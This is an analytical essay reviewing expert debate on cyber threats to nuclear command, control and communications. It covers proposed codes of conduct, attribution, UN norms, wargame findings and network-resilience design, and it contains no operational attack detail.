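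Unal and Afina conclude that states should rely on voluntary instruments, such as political declarations, to shape and restrain behaviour in the short term, while working to make the security environment fit for binding legal commitments in the long term. Cyber resilience, which the explainer calls "the best way forward", should improve throughout. They also want states to consider new verification methods and incentives for compliance, but they describe none. They do not entirely rule out the more aggressive options, because they see some value in flexibility.

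In July 2020, Afina and colleagues left open whether to deter attackers by punishment or by denial, which means having defences good enough to make an attack pointless. The emphasis on resilience partly answers that question. Denial has the advantage of working even when nobody knows who the attacker is.

### Attribution and time

Unal and Afina appear to contradict themselves on attribution. When discussing a code of conduct, they describe attribution as less of a challenge than presenting the evidence, but they make attribution their first objection to hacking back.

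Timing explains most of the contradiction. A state can wait four months to accuse another of breaking a code, as happened with SolarWinds, but it has to reply much faster in the middle of a nuclear crisis. In peacetime, however, a victim can take as long as it likes before hacking back. Attribution is then a much weaker objection, and the case against hacking back has to rest on escalation, hidden connections and the law.

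The slowness of forensic work also limits the code. The code would matter most in a crisis, when a government that finds an intruder needs to know within hours whether its rival has violated it. The code cannot speed up the forensic work and can at most reduce the number of intrusions.

### Which systems would a norm protect?

States that promise not to interfere with nuclear assets need some idea of which assets are nuclear. Entanglement, the use of the same satellites, sensors or links for both nuclear and conventional forces, makes them hard to tell apart from conventional ones. Afina and colleagues summarise two ways the nuclear policy scholar James Acton says entanglement could lead to escalation. A state might mistake an attack on shared systems for preparation for a nuclear strike. It might also fear losing the ability to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces and act before that happened.

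Afina and colleagues reply that "escalation is a choice" and that these scenarios assume that states have already adopted an escalatory posture. That is fair, but leaders with only a few minutes and false data may choose badly.

The drafters of a code would have to decide which systems it covers. A code limited to purely nuclear equipment would leave out shared early-warning satellites, where false data could do enormous harm. Covering everything with a nuclear function would extend the code to communications, navigation and weather satellites, which armed forces would probably target in a conventional war. It might also tempt states to protect conventional forces by labelling them nuclear. Publishing a list of protected systems would settle some disputes but would also help attackers find targets.

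Unal and Afina do not settle what their code of conduct would forbid, either. They first describe a promise not to attack nuclear assets, and later a commitment to refrain from cyber operations against them, which would include spying. Intelligence agencies will be very reluctant to stop watching rival nuclear forces. But a victim often can't tell whether malware in its network is there to copy data or to sabotage something later, so a promise that still allowed spying would leave the victim unsure of the intruder's purpose.

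Existing law does not fill the gap. In the legal chapter of their 2020 paper, Afina and colleagues apply the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. Navigation satellites guide weapons but also keep time for civilian infrastructure, so the legality of attacking them depends partly on whether doing so would bring a "definite military advantage" at the time. The first *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts, treats any object with both military and civilian uses as a military objective.

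Attackers cannot easily predict the harm they will do. For example, an intruder who means only to change a system's settings could make the hardware overheat and damage it. Defending states must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks. Afina and colleagues suggest studying how far this duty covers shared systems such as weather satellites. If it covers such systems broadly, mixing military and civilian uses could become a legal problem for the satellite's owner as well as for the attacker.

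These rules of war apply only in armed conflict, and governments may disagree about whether a cyber operation has started one, or whether a low-impact intrusion counts as an "attack". Malicious code planted in peacetime could therefore fall outside them. The rules also do little for nuclear stability, although they protect civilians who share a satellite with the military. For example, a bunker used only for nuclear command is a military target in wartime, even if interfering with it would be dangerous. An effective norm would have to forbid some things that the law of war allows.

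### What governments have agreed since 2020

Unal and Afina predicted that two UN groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, one made up of governmental experts and the other a working group open to all member states, were unlikely to achieve a multilateral agreement or code of conduct in the near term. Both reached consensus within six months, in March and May 2021. Their reports reaffirmed eleven voluntary norms from 2015, including one against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. These norms are a kind of code of conduct, so the forecast was slightly too pessimistic about cyberspace in general. It was right about nuclear weapons, since neither group produced a rule specific to them.

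A second working group finished in July 2025, again by consensus. It agreed on a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, but not on a binding treaty or a rule for NC3. In May 2024, as a result of the same talks, the UN opened a global directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. The directory loosely resembles the hotlines that Unal and Lewis wanted and is useful for ordinary incidents, but it is much too general for leaders in a nuclear crisis.

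Unal and Afina cited a British initiative on responsible behaviour in outer space as an example of a voluntary approach. Its results have been mixed. The UN General Assembly backed it in December 2020, but less than a year later Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering debris in orbit. A UN working group on the subject ended in 2023 without agreeing on a report.

A narrower pledge was more successful. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and in December of that year the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on other states to make the same commitment. It received 155 votes in favour, with Russia and China voting against. Voluntary pledges can evidently spread quickly among willing states, but an effective code on nuclear command would also need to include reluctant ones. Compliance would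 be harder to check too, because outsiders can't see an intrusion into a closed network, whereas many countries can track the debris of a destroyed satellite.

Declarations on nuclear weapons themselves have a poor record. On 3 January 2022 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Eight weeks later Putin ordered a nuclear alert. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is closer to what Unal and Afina had in mind because it concerns nuclear command, but it did not address cyber operations and required little of either side.

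New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Diplomats were still discussing proposals for reducing nuclear risk late that year. UNIDIR's *Putting the disarmament machinery to work for nuclear risk reduction* (2026), a notice from 26 November, advertises a webinar to review states' ideas and discuss how to turn "political momentum into practical steps".

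## Where other experts agree and disagree

Specialists have rarely criticized Unal directly and have cited her far more often. Most of the work relevant to her recommendations comes from people who studied the same problems independently, and they disagree with one another at least as much as with her.

### Direct responses

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation circulated *Cyber Armageddon* in April 2018 with a short summary and a quotation, but did not comment on whether Unal was right. In *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes*, Klare (2019), a peace studies scholar, recommends her 2018 paper with Lewis as a "thorough assessment" of the weaknesses in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Klare is more alarmed than Unal and Lewis were. He writes that the major powers' NC3 systems are "probably infested with malware", although the public evidence he cites is mostly about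 electricity grids, Iranian centrifuges and North Korean missile tests.

In UNIDIR's *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus*, Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021) thank Unal for her input and cite her on how attackers could get in, on spoofing, and on checking suppliers and subcontractors. They also ask what kind of intrusion a nuclear-armed state might answer with nuclear weapons, a question Unal mostly did not address. They conclude from published doctrines that the red lines begin with threats to a state's ability to retaliate. Beyond that, the doctrines are vague, especially about critical infrastructure, which every state defines for itself. Wan and colleagues don't dispute any of Unal's claims, and their recommendations are close to hers, but because they consulted her, their agreement is not quite independent confirmation.

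Schneider (2026), who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, comes closest to criticism in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She cites Unal and Lewis twice, both times in a footnote that lists several other works. She also complains, without saying which works she means, that far too much of the literature rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyber operations can do and how leaders would respond. The complaint would fit Unal and Lewis's barely explained claim that doubts about weapons make a crisis more dangerous, but it hardly fits their advice on suppliers. Schneider also predicts that cyber operations will not have the "Armageddon effects" many people fear. Nothing suggests that she is replying to the title of Unal's article, and the article was itself fairly sceptical.

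None of these authors explicitly rejects any of Unal's arguments. That is only weak evidence that the arguments are right, because authors often cite policy papers as background, and there is little to dispute in advice to audit suppliers.

### Does uncertainty cause panic or caution?

Unal and Lewis feared that a government unsure of its weapons would behave dangerously in a crisis. The usual explanation is that leaders who think an intruder is about to cut off their launch orders may prefer to fire while they can, a logic known as "use them or lose them." Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned in the 1980s that fear for their command systems might push the superpowers to strike first. Klare adds that malware could be dangerous without doing anything, because leaders who learn it is there may distrust their early-warning systems and overreact to an ambiguous signal.

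The best evidence against this view comes from a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each playing the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

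The designers randomly gave each team an "exploit" that could cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, a matching weakness in its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), both, or neither. They described the exploit and the weakness in nearly identical words. In either case the attack would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
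|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Teams that had only a weakness were no quicker to go on alert than teams with neither. Among their players, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

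The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Forty-three teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on NC3. Almost a third of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, a sign of how much people expect from these weapons.

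Nuclear weapons featured in 9 per cent of the second-scenario games, or about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be chance. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the probability that all nine or ten teams that used nuclear weapons had one would be less than 1 in 500.

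But the game did not test spoofing, the danger that worries Unal most. The weakness could stop a team from launching, but it could not make the team see missiles that did not exist. Players also faced no live opponent and had about three hours for the two scenarios, whereas a president with a false warning would have minutes. Only 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise. The results therefore count against the idea that doubt alone leads quickly to a launch, but they are little help in judging the risk from spoofing.

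Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) supports another of Unal and Lewis's scenarios, in which a state secretly disables its rival's weapons and grows bolder. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem and considers it the most dangerous of 21 possible routes from cyber operations to nuclear escalation.

In a hypothetical example, two states dispute territory worth 100 points. Both think that they are equally likely to win a war and that fighting would do each of them 30 points of harm, so each expects 20 from fighting (half of 100, minus 30). Many divisions of the territory would give both more than 20, and any of these would be better for both than war.

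Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points, and one secretly disables the other's nuclear launch system. The attacker thinks it has a 95% chance of winning a war and would lose only 5 points in the fighting, so it will accept no less than 90. The victim doesn't know about the attack and still demands 20. Together they want 110 points, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. The attacker could resolve this by revealing the attack, but the victim would then repair the system.

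Lindsay finds this scenario so worrying because nobody in it panics or misreads a screen. Still, he considers only four of the 21 routes plausible and all of them very unlikely, so his view of the odds is close to Unal's.

Although the vulnerable teams were cautious about firing first, some wanted to automate their nuclear forces or let lower-ranking commanders launch. One team authorised those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on NC3 alone. Such precautions remove the "use them or lose them" pressure but make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

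Unal's main texts predate these results, so any reply has to be inferred. She could fairly answer that doubt is harmful because it leads to precautions like these, and that the 2018 paper already covered an attacker's overconfidence. But she would have to give up the simpler claim that suspicion by itself makes leaders more likely to fire.

Schneider has moved towards Unal's view on spoofing. In her 2026 article, she concludes that the most likely and most dangerous operations are those that corrupt data and destroy trust in it. She is somewhat reassured that people have so far treated nuclear false alarms with great caution. This record offers only limited reassurance, because few people would have survived to study a false alarm that ended in nuclear war. Her article rests mainly on theory about how networks fail, so its hypotheses also need testing.

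### Would states keep out of each other's systems?

Lindsay thinks that a promise not to enter NC3 would not be credible, because states want intelligence about their rivals' nuclear forces in peacetime and want to be able to stop those forces from firing in a war. An attack on NC3 takes long reconnaissance, custom-built software and rehearsal, so states have to break into these systems before a war starts.

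Secrecy makes a ban even harder, because a cyber weapon works only while the victim doesn't know about it. A ban would, as Lindsay puts it, require states "to promise not to lie", and a dishonest state would willingly make that promise. He gives the example of Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet command, which Warsaw Pact officials discovered through espionage. Schneider and colleagues also warn that a norm against attacking NC3 "may be difficult to reach", since even players in their wargame who were vulnerable themselves used their exploits once the crisis became serious.

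However, Lindsay also thinks these operations are so hard that few states could carry one out, and those states would want nuclear weapons of their own in case it failed. An agreement among a handful of governments would therefore cover most of the danger, although it would have to include bitter rivals. He considers pairings such as the United States and North Korea the most dangerous, because a strong cyber power faces a small arsenal with weak defences. The United States would give up the most by promising restraint, and North Korea has little reason to believe the promise.

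Stevens, in *Cyber Doctrines and the Risk of Nuclear Crisis Instability. Part 1*, an undated blog post for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers two remedies, norms against targeting nuclear systems and unilateral restraint. He argues that American doctrine undermines both. Under a policy called persistent engagement, US Cyber Command works continuously against adversaries' networks to stop attacks before they reach American ones. An adversary sees only more intrusions, and if its nuclear and conventional forces share a network, it may conclude that the United States is targeting its nuclear deterrent.

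Stevens's second complaint is about control over cyber operations. A 2018 presidential memorandum removed the requirement for the president to approve them, and Congress did not see the memorandum until March 2020. Senior civilians may therefore not know which systems their own agencies have entered, and a leader who doesn't know this cannot honestly reassure a rival during a crisis. Stevens was an intern at the Council when he wrote this, and approval rules may have changed since, but the argument applies to any government that delegates such decisions.

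Supporters of a promise not to hack nuclear command systems can argue, as Unal and Afina did, that a state is safer if its rival's warning system works properly. Klare thinks the chance that the United States, Russia and China will accept general limits on cyberweapons is "virtually nil", but he is more hopeful about a narrower ban on planting malware in each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems. As a precedent, he cites the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against stealing commercial secrets, after which Chinese cyber espionage in the United States declined for a time. Wan and colleagues note that before the June 2021 summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, American officials reportedly wanted a similar deal on nuclear command, though only for peacetime.

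India and Pakistan went further on paper in 1988, when they agreed not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations. Wan and colleagues think this wording could cover cyberattacks. The agreement is a useful model of restraint between enemies, but it protects reactors and fuel plants, which are much less tempting targets than NC3 because neither side needs to disable them to survive a nuclear war.

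Lindsay's argument is strong against a promise never to enter NC3 but weaker against a promise never to alter or disable it in peacetime, because the second promise would still allow spying. Even under that promise, a victim could only guess at an intruder's purpose. Lindsay observes that the intruder might just want to confirm that the rival's deterrent is sound, and the victim would still assume the worst.

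Wan and colleagues make a more practical proposal: only the highest level of government could approve an operation against nuclear systems, much as with a nuclear launch. This would address Stevens's complaint about control, and a state could adopt this rule alone. Wan and colleagues also suggest that states notify each other of cyber exercises, as they do for other large military exercises.

Unal recommended improving resilience first and pursuing norms alongside it. The wargame provides a better argument for that order than she had at the time. Players used the exploit because they were confident it would work, so Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more routes and fewer central hubs, which would make attackers less sure of success. States would then give up less by promising not to use such exploits.

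### A declaration or a detailed code?

Unal and Afina wanted political declarations in the short term and binding commitments later. Emily Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, also thinks a treaty is out of reach for now, but she wants something much more detailed. In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, Crawford (2026) models her proposal on the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles. Its 144 subscribing states promise to announce missile and space launches in advance and to report on their missile policies every year.

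Crawford's draft has fifteen rules. The first six restate existing law, including the duty of launch crews to refuse a manifestly illegal order. The other nine are recommended practice, and Unal would probably welcome most of them. They include secure hotlines between nuclear-armed states, a requirement that at least two people agree to any launch, a ban on leaving launch decisions to artificial intelligence, and limits on sharing NC3 hardware and software with other systems. Another rule forbids countermeasures and reprisals against a state's NC3, which would rule out the most dangerous kind of hack-back.

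Unal and Afina's code regulates what states do to their rivals, while Crawford's mostly regulates how each state runs its own system. None of Crawford's fifteen rules plainly forbids a state to enter a rival's NC3 in peacetime. One protects the high command during nuclear operations, and the rule on countermeasures covers retaliation. A government could arguably follow all fifteen and still plant malware in a foreign radar network. This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, though a sixteenth rule would easily fill it.

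Crawford's approach has the advantage of needing much less trust than a promise to stay out of other states' computers, because a state that separates its networks or requires two people for a launch becomes safer even if nobody else follows the code. A short declaration is quicker to agree on, but governments could easily sign it without changing anything they do.

The Hague Code of Conduct on missiles is only a moderately encouraging precedent. Announcing a missile test protects a state from having the test mistaken for an attack, and other states can check the announcement by watching the launch. A report on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) offers less of this benefit, and it could reveal a network's design, which Unal and Afina warn could help an attacker. The monitoring body Crawford wants could collect reports and press states to comply without being able to find hidden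 malware. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined even the easier missile code.

Schneider's 2026 article raises a problem for Crawford's rule that NC3 should have its own communications. Separation prevents a conventional attack from hitting nuclear systems by mistake. But if the separate network has only a few large hubs, an attacker can be more certain of what it is attacking and what the damage will be, and may be more willing to strike first. Schneider considers separate networks safest when they also have many small nodes and routes. Crawford's rule needs that condition, although it makes for the most expensive design.

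### How far can technical protection go?

Everyone in this debate wants better security, but they disagree about what will remain dangerous afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argued in its 2018 report *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* that technical measures cannot remove the threat, so governments also have to change how they plan to use nuclear weapons. Page Stoutland and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer, who wrote it, gave the example of a flaw that enters a weapon through its supply chain and destroys confidence in the deterrent. They wanted the United States to open talks with Russia on cyber threats and to make sure that leaders would not rush decisions after a false warning.

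Andrew Futter, a scholar of nuclear politics at the University of Leicester, is doubtful for a more basic reason. In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), he treats hacking as a new form of an old problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise, but measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. Lindsay describes the same dilemma. Weapons that are ready to fire immediately are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons with many safeguards are easier for an enemy to destroy or deactivate. Software updates cannot remove this trade-off, and digital technology adds complexity that operators may not fully understand.

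Wan and colleagues likewise point out that protecting systems from hackers does not prevent accidents. They cite an expert who called early-warning systems "moderately" if not "disastrously" complex. False alarms have come from training mix-ups such as the NORAD tape, from faulty chips, and from natural phenomena that computers misidentified as missiles.

Unal is less optimistic about technology than her technical proposals alone might suggest. She and her co-authors accepted that some risk would remain, and they asked for hotlines and slower decisions as well as audits. Her main difference with Futter is over complexity. Futter's argument favours simple systems, because engineers can understand and check them, but the diverse back-ups that Unal and Afina want make systems more complex.

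Schneider's work on networks suggests that each side is right about a different danger. Adding more sensors and routes makes it harder to blind a state or cut off its orders, since an attacker would need a separate way into each. But the extra data also has to pass through processing centres, where algorithms sort it in ways operators may not understand. A small manipulation there could make people distrust everything on their screens.

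This is a good reason to use different designs for different jobs. Communications that carry a launch order need several independent routes. The equipment leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way should be as simple as possible, and at least one of their information sources should bypass the main processing centre. Unal's call for diversity is compatible with this, although she never divided the system this way.

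Launch communications that can survive an attack would also give leaders the extra time Unal and Lewis wanted, by letting them wait out a doubtful warning. Some analysts would go further and take missiles off high alert, so that nobody could fire them within minutes. The main objection is that rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that a cyberattack could prevent them from doing so. Waiting out warnings avoids that race because the missiles stay ready, but it works only if leaders trust their surviving forces enough to hold fire when a warning might be real.
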